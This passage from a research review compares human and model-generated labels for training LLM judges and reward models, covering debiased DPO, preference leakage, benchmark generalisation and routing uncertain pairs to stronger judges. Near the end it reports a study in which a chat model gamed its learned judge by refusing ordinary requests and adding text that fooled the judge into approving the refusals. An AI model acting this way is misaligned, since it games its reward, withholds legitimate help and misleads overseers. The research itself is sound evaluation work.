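Instead of repairing labels one by one, a developer can estimate how the labelling model errs and allow for it in training. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, do this for image generators. People choose the better image in a small share of the pairs, and a model labels all of them. If ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair under a given label, their loss is

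average of ℓ(model label) over all pairs + average of [ℓ(human label) − ℓ(model label)] over the human-labelled pairs.

The second average measures how much the loss changes when a person's label replaces the model's. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the total is on average the same as if people had labelled every pair, however biased the model is. Prediction-powered inference corrects a benchmark score in the same way.

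The effect on a single pair is easier to see if 1 stands for "B is better" and 0 for "A is better". Write m for the model's label, h for the human label, N for the number of pairs and n for the number with human labels. Pairs without a human label keep m as their training target. The others get the target

m + (N/n) × (h − m).

Suppose people label one pair in four, so N/n is 4, and verdicts are coded as 0 for A and 1 for B. The model says B for four similar pairs, and the person who checks one of them says A. That pair's target becomes 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, while the other three stay at 1. The average of the four is 0, which matches the human verdict, so the correction to the checked pair offsets the same mistake in the three unchecked pairs. If the person had agreed with the model, all four targets would have stayed at 1.

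In the main experiment, 1,250 pairs had human labels, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL labelled another 3,750. The training batches contained equal numbers of each, so the multiplier was 2. The table shows PickScore results for two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. PickScore is an automatic measure of how much people would like an image.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
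|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 model, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels with the correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The differences look small, but repeated runs varied by less than 0.02. Adding three times as many model labels without the correction made little difference to SDXL and slightly harmed the older generator. With the correction, the same labels did about as well as four times as many human labels. People who compared the images saw a similar but less complete improvement. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected generator to the one with uncorrected mixed labels 54.1% of the time, and the all-human generator to the corrected one 54.0% of the time.

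The correction helped most where the labelling model was most biased. Qwen agreed with people on about 83% of these pairs and about 93% of those in a second dataset, where the correction raised PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.03 over simple mixing. The corrected method was also less sensitive to the choice of labelling model. Results with CLIP, an older model whose labels were right only half the time, stayed close to those with Qwen.

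The multiplier makes the method vulnerable when human labels are very scarce. If people label 1% of the pairs and the batches reflect that share, each disagreement counts 100 times, even when the annotator clicked the wrong image by mistake. Pham and colleagues tested as few as 100 human labels among 5,000 pairs, and the correction still beat simple mixing, though by less than it did with 1,250 human labels.

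All of this concerns image generation, but the formula doesn't depend on images, and the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models has a similar form, so the idea should also work for text evaluators. How much it would help them depends on how biased the labelling model is and how consistently it errs.

### Varying the human share for text

Work on text began to address that question in 2026. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops its own debiased version of DPO for language models. It warns that mixing a few human comparisons into a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the AI's bias and may reinforce it.

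*ABC-Align* (2026) tests a correction on a text reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. It keeps the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and simulates a teacher's labels on the rest by randomly reversing 5%, 10% or 20% of the originals. Random reversals lack the systematic error that such corrections are meant for, so a further test uses a real model whose disagreements with people are mostly about the style of the responses. The original labels, which stand in for human labels, come from Skywork's earlier collection of 80,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the training data of that generation as a mixture of human preferences and synthetic data, so the experiment varies the share of trusted labels rather than strictly human ones.

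EnGRICH's judge improved with more human critiques, but only the helper that writes checklists needed them. It got better at choosing what to look for, while the helper that marks critiques against a checklist was accurate from the start. Human critiques alone were not enough. When Li and colleagues trained the checklist writer on human critiques and then froze it, their larger judge averaged 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% of a judge trained only on verdicts. The average reached 70.3% only when the checklist writer kept learning from ordinary preference labels during the judge's training.

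The results for mixtures were less encouraging in the fixed-budget study by Banerjee and colleagues. They spent $13,000 on combinations of human and synthetic preferences, with 95–99% of the money going to human preferences. Because synthetic pairs are cheap, even the mixture with 99% of its budget spent on human preferences had more synthetic chat examples (about 12,700) than human ones (9,900). In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources. For one model's summaries, the mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons with a reference, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

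This doesn't contradict HyPER. Banerjee and colleagues combined two datasets with different prompts and responses, without choosing which examples people should label, and trained chat models on the result. The synthetic figure was also the best from several budgets, which gives it a small advantage over any single mixture. The study is good evidence against combining datasets in proportion to a budget, but the researchers left to future work the more promising option of adding a small amount of human data aimed at the synthetic data's weaknesses.

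### Four uses for a human label

In these experiments, human labels serve as training data, as examples for a labelling model, as a validation set and as a way to correct model labels. The evidence for each is uneven:

| Use of human labels | Main evidence | Strength for text evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Human filtering gained 2.3 points in one round of Skywork's pipeline. HyPER's mixtures beat model labels alone. | Good, if annotators have guidelines and tools |
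| Examples for a labelling model | Similar human-labelled pairs gained 0.9 points in one round of Skywork's pipeline. | Moderate, from one project |
| Validation set | Skywork's gold pairs selected reward models and exposed their weaknesses. | No separate ablation |
| Correcting likely mistakes | RLTHF's targeted labels far outperformed random ones. | Moderate, with simulated annotators |
| Correcting average bias | Debiased DPO nearly matched four times as many human labels. | Weak, as the main results are for images |

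The ablations most strongly support using human labels as training data, especially on pairs that a model is likely to get wrong. Using them as examples brought a smaller gain but requires almost no extra human work. One gold pair can guide the labelling of many others, whereas a label used only for training teaches the evaluator about one pair. Skywork's results suggest using human labels in both ways, since its gold reward model and its guided language models each caught errors in the existing labels.

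A validation set is hard to do without, although nobody has measured how much it contributes on its own. HyPER needs one to score its trial mixtures, and a developer needs some trusted labels to know whether a labelling model is biased. These labels should come from a random sample of the pairs, because checking only the pairs where a model seems likely to be wrong will make it look worse than it is.

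The two kinds of correction conflict in the same way, because RLTHF deliberately picks doubtful pairs, while debiased DPO needs the human-labelled pairs to represent the rest. The theory behind debiased DPO allows a compromise, since the chance that a person labels a pair can vary as long as the developer knows it. People could label half of the doubtful pairs and a twentieth of the easy ones, with multipliers of 2 and 20 respectively. They would then spend most of their effort where mistakes are likely, and the sample of easy pairs would still reveal errors that the labelling model makes with confidence.

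## How evaluators trained on each source perform on unfamiliar tasks

Users eventually give an evaluator questions, criteria and responses unlike anything in its training data. If evaluators learn to judge better from one source of labels than from another, the advantage should appear on this unfamiliar material. Many researchers have tested evaluators on such material, but they rarely change only the label source. Their results are therefore better evidence about trained evaluators in general than about how human and model labels compare.

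### Four early judges on each other's tests

The first trained judges did well on the tests their developers chose. *JudgeLM*, for example, reports that a fine-tuned judge can surpass its teacher, GPT-4, on some benchmarks. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four such judges on each other's test sets in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Bold marks a judge's result on its own test.

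| Judge | Who gave the training verdicts | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 | **82.4%** | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | **69.0%** | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | People | 77.8% | 72.2% | **53.6%** | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | GPT-4 | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | **0.86** |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

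The last column shows a correlation because Prometheus scores answers one at a time. The researchers used it on pairs by having it grade each answer and then comparing the grades.

On their own tests, three of the judges came within 7 points of GPT-4, and Prometheus beat it. On the other tests they fell behind GPT-4, in some cases by 30 points. The judges were also trained only on single exchanges, and they scored 49–55% on MT-Bench's longer conversations, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

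The trained evaluators did worst on LLMBar, a benchmark with four adversarial sets in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one. They chose correctly in 17–47% of these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 did so in 64–77%. Auto-J scored 21–24% on three of the four sets, despite the human verdicts in its training data.

On the ordinary tests, Auto-J adapted best and even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. The human labels may explain this, but so may Auto-J's size, which is nearly twice that of PandaLM and JudgeLM, or its training in both comparing answers and scoring them individually.

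Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a judge into a narrow classifier. When they trained DeBERTa on JudgeLM's data, it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM, which is about 20 times larger. JudgeLM and PandaLM also kept to their usual output format when asked to explain before deciding. The claim that the judges ignore new criteria is less secure, because Auto-J's accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 71.8% to 86.9% when the researchers adapted the prompt to safety.

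The comparison omits an important control: the scores of the original models before they were trained as judges. GPT-4 is far larger than any of these models, so the gap shows only that training did not turn a small 2023 model into a general judge, not that it damaged the model's general ability. *FairJudge* (2026) reports more encouraging results for recent methods. Its judges, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat PandaLM and JudgeLM across three benchmarks, but three benchmarks and two older judges are weak evidence of generalisation.

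### Why SFR-Judge's comparison can't rank label sources

For SFR-Judge, Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of judges on seven sets of pairs. Two of the sets are each unusually close to a particular team's training data. The Prometheus 2 team made PreferenceBench to test the skill it had trained for, judging by a custom rubric. The team that built the OffsetBias training set also made EvalBiasBench, which contains wrong answers with attractive features such as length or precise percentages. The last column below excludes these two sets.

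| Judge | Training labels | PreferenceBench | EvalBiasBench | All seven | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | Model | 95.2 | 40.0 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | By construction | 89.6 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | Mixed | 94.4 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| SFR-Judge-70B | Mixed | 96.3 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | – | 78.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

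SFR-Judge's training data included both the Prometheus and the OffsetBias sets, so neither of these tests was really unfamiliar to it. Excluding these two tests shrinks SFR-Judge-8B's lead over GPT-4o from 4.1 points to 0.9. The reported scores also favor judges with a position bias, because the researchers ran both orders of the responses and reported the better result for every benchmark except RewardBench.

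Prometheus's 55-point drop between the two benchmarks may not be due to its model-generated labels. The Self-Taught Evaluator also learned from no new human verdicts, and it scored 90.0 on EvalBiasBench. It has ten times as many parameters as Prometheus-2-7B and a newer base model, and either could account for much of the difference.

The two 70-billion-parameter judges make a closer comparison, since both started from Llama 3.1. The mixed-source judge leads by 2 points. However, it also had many times more training pairs, used a different training method, and was trained on scoring and classification as well as comparison, so the lead can't be attributed to its human labels. Even the Self-Taught Evaluator's own comparison with HelpSteer2 doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the questions and responses differed too.

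The variety of tasks in the training data seems to matter a great deal. In one test, judges had to decide whether a document supports a claim, answering yes or no. Prometheus-2-7B, trained on GPT-4's verdicts, was right 38.6% of the time, and Auto-J, trained on human verdicts, was right 40.7% of the time. SFR-Judge-8B, the only one of the three trained on yes-or-no questions, was right 78.0% of the time.

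Wang and colleagues also tested whether broad training helps a judge learn a new task. They trained SFR-Judge-8B and the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 12,500 pairs about faithfulness to a source document. On a benchmark for this task, SFR-Judge scored 55.6% and Llama 45.2%. The comparison controls for the base model's family and size, but the new pairs came from RAGTruth, which was already among SFR-Judge's training sources. Part of the 10-point advantage may therefore come from training on familiar material a second time.

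### Gains over the starting model

Vu and colleagues compared FLAMe, their judge trained on human judgements, with PaLM-2-24B, the model it started from, so the two have the same size and base model. Across the 11 held-out benchmarks, PaLM-2-24B averages 55.3 and FLAMe averages 67.3, slightly above GPT-4's 65.6.

Most of the 12-point gain comes from four benchmarks, on which FLAMe improved by 23 to 35 points. On the other seven, the average gain was 3.4 points, and FLAMe did no better than PaLM-2 at assessing paraphrases or predicting which poem people prefer. Most of these tests used samples of up to 256 examples, so a difference of 3 or 4 points on any one of them could be due to chance.

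"Held-out" is also used loosely here. The largest gain, from 13.3 to 48.0, was on scoring summaries from a dataset whose pairwise comparisons FLAMe had trained on. The headline result, that FLAMe beats the proprietary models on 8 of 12 benchmarks, uses the best of three FLAMe versions on each benchmark. The basic version beats them on six. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that training on a broad collection of human judgements helps an evaluator on unfamiliar tasks, though nobody has trained the same model on a matching collection of model labels.

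Xu and colleagues report the same kind of control for FARE, whose labels come from people, models and answer keys. The scores date from late 2025, when GPT-5 was a leading model.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B (starting model) | FARE-20B | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
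| When2Call (use of software tools) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench (finding the wrong step) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

Training helped most with tool use and step-by-step checking, two tasks for which the team had assembled training data. On these tasks, the trained 20-billion-parameter model, FARE 20, matched GPT-5. On JudgeBench, which requires the judge to work through hard problems, training added 5 points, but FARE 20 still trailed GPT-5. No set of labels is likely to close that gap if the judge can't solve the problems.

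The starting model can affect an evaluator's score more than judge training does. J1, trained from a 70-billion-parameter Llama on constructed pairs, scored 60.0 on JudgeBench, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 59.4 before any judge training. A reader comparing J1 with FARE could easily mistake progress in base models for an effect of FARE's more varied labels.

### High RewardBench scores and newer benchmarks

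Developers of reward models long treated RewardBench as the main measure of progress. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. The scores correlate positively overall, but a model that scores above 90 on RewardBench may do better, the same or worse on the newer benchmarks than one that scores about 80. The examples below show the average over six other benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and both halves of PPE.

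| Evaluator | RewardBench | Average of six others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 84.2 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 63.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 93.7 | 76.9 |
| LDL-Reward, 27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |

The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters differ by less than a point on RewardBench and by almost 12 points on the other tests. The smallest model in the table scores nearly 10 points below LDL-Reward on RewardBench but does better on the newer benchmarks, even though LDL-Reward is 45 times its size.

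One likely reason is that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Vu and colleagues found that, across versions of FLAMe, RewardBench scores correlated only weakly with scores on the other held-out tasks, so they had no substitute for RewardBench when tuning FLAMe's training mixture.

This weakens several of the comparisons between label sources, including the Self-Taught Evaluator's, because RewardBench is their main measure. When scores are above 85, a lead of 1 or 2 points on RewardBench is weak evidence of which labels produce the better judge for other tasks.

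### Preference leakage

Preference leakage, a judge's tendency to favour models trained on its own or a related model's output, can also make a test misleading. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured the problem in *Preference Leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate "student" model was trained to imitate each one's answers. The students started from the base versions of Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5-14B, which had no assistant training that might carry another model's preferences. The models that had taught the students then judged them against each other in pairs on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

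Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to model i's student, and AVG(i, j) for the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score for the pair is

PLS = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)].

Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges. The 60% from its own teacher is 20% above that average, so the score is 20%. If the judges agree on both students' win rates, the score is zero.

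| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large effects involve Gemini. The score combines the two judges' behaviour, so it doesn't distinguish between both favouring their own students and only one doing so strongly. GPT-4o and Llama may simply have similar preferences. The evidence that leakage can be large is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects most pairs of models.

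The leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that generated the data. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families, it was 23.6% when the same model did both jobs, 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model, and 2.8% when it was an older related model. Mixing in other data reduced the leakage proportionally, but there was no safe threshold.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small trained classifier identified the right student 82% of the time, so the answers did contain detectable signs of which student wrote them. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting instead cut it to 9.8%.

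Leakage was 23.6% when the students imitated the generator's answers, but 5.2% when the generator only judged pairs of answers and the students learned from those verdicts through DPO. Model-written responses may therefore pass on more of a model's preferences than model labels do, although the two setups also differed in training method.

Li and colleagues used only prompted models as judges in this study and did not train any evaluators. An evaluator trained on GPT-4's judgments could plausibly favour models trained on GPT-4's outputs too, but this is an inference.

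### Tests whose answers come from a model

If GPT-4 labelled both an evaluator's training set and the benchmark, the evaluator can score well by learning GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 labelled two of the four test sets that Huang and colleagues used. When Prometheus beats GPT-4 on the Prometheus test set, it has matched the original GPT-4 scores more closely than a later version of GPT-4 did, but it may not be a better evaluator.

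Detecting this requires a benchmark with human and model scores for the same responses. Two of the benchmarks used to evaluate SFR-Judge have both. The table shows how well each judge's scores correlate with the human scores and with the model scores.

| Judge | BiGGen Bench: people | BiGGen Bench: GPT-4 | FLASK: people | FLASK: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
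| Auto-J-13B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| SFR-Judge-70B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Every judge here correlates better with GPT-4 than with people. This doesn't prove a shared bias, because GPT-4's scores may contain less random noise than a human rater's, which would raise every judge's correlation. On BiGGen Bench, switching the reference from people to GPT-4 raises Auto-J's correlation by about the same proportion as Prometheus's, even though Auto-J was trained on human verdicts. On FLASK, the same switch raises Prometheus's correlation by 0.09 and Auto-J's by only 0.02, which looks more like a preference inherited from GPT-4. The evidence is too mixed to tell which explanation is right, and Auto-J is an imperfect control because GPT-4 wrote its critiques.

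The choice of reference scores can still change the ranking. SFR-Judge-70B's overall average for scoring single answers is 0.76, just above GPT-4o's 0.75, but four of the six sets of reference scores used for those averages come from GPT-4. On the two sets scored by humans, GPT-4o is slightly ahead. SFR-Judge's overall lead depends on FeedbackBench, which has GPT-4 labels and comes from the Prometheus project, one of SFR-Judge's training sources.

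### Evaluators that train other models

A harder test is to use the evaluator as the source of reward in training and then assess the resulting model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with labels from a single source, the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict the scores, and each of these judges then supplied the reward for training chat models. gpt-oss-120b assessed those chat models on 1,000 new prompts.

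Some judges gave a score directly and others reasoned first. Some of the reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the rest had reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's α) on a fixed test of 738 examples, alongside the outcome of training.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Chat models' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
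|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.86 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 0.89 | High |

In the first three rows, the chat models' rewards from their own judge kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of them fell. These failures included the judge with the best agreement, and two judges with almost identical agreement had opposite outcomes. Training pushes a model toward unusual responses that its judge overrates. A fixed test contains ordinary responses, so it could not measure how the judge would score the unusual ones.

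The results in the last two rows were not successes either. A chat model trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. Rewriting the instructions to gpt-oss-120b did not stop it from being fooled. GPT-4.1 was also fooled as the judge for Arena-Hard, where the 8-billion-parameter chat model scored 89.6% on creative writing and outranked Gemini 2.5.

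The better judges matched the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, so closely that they made the same mistakes, and even perfect agreement with it would not have fixed this. People found the problem by reading the answers. The study did not include a judge trained on human labels. Such a judge might also have scored these responses wrongly, since they were so unlike its training data, but human labels in the final assessment would have revealed the failure.

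Xu and colleagues used FARE-20B to check a model's answers against references during training on reasoning questions. The trained model averaged 45.2% across six benchmarks, a relative improvement of 14% over a model trained with simple text matching. The benchmarks have answer keys, so measuring this improvement does not depend on another evaluator's judgments.

### Sending unfamiliar cases to a stronger judge

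An evaluator that could detect unfamiliar cases could pass them to another model. Huang and colleagues tried this with their older judges by sending the half of the cases with the least confident verdicts to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average over four test sets rose from 69.7 to 77.5, close to the 78.9 achieved when GPT-4 judged every case.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model that compares two responses at once, using 6,766 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. It was right on 79% of that dataset's validation pairs but 68% of RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs it scored 45%, which is below chance.

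A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because two responses are nearly equal or because its training data contained nothing like them. A stronger judge is more likely to help in the second case. The researchers therefore used the reward model's internal representation to measure how far each pair lay from the training data, and sent the most distant pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. As a control, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

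| Share of RM-Bench sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most unfamiliar pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training as a judge, far outperformed the human-trained model. The human-trained model had only 8 billion parameters and a small training set, so this result doesn't establish how useful human labels are for training.

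The benefit shrank when the evaluator was used to train a chat model. When the evaluator had no help from DeepSeek-R1, the chat model won 28.1% of its Arena-Hard comparisons. Sending the most unfamiliar 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, and sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. One of the smaller random samples gave 26.5%, which is worse than no help, so differences of this size may be partly noise. Arena-Hard also relies on an LLM judge, the kind of assessment that gave misleading results in Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

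The researchers suggest that the same method could send unfamiliar pairs to human annotators instead. The new labels would cover responses that the model being trained produces but the original human dataset lacks.
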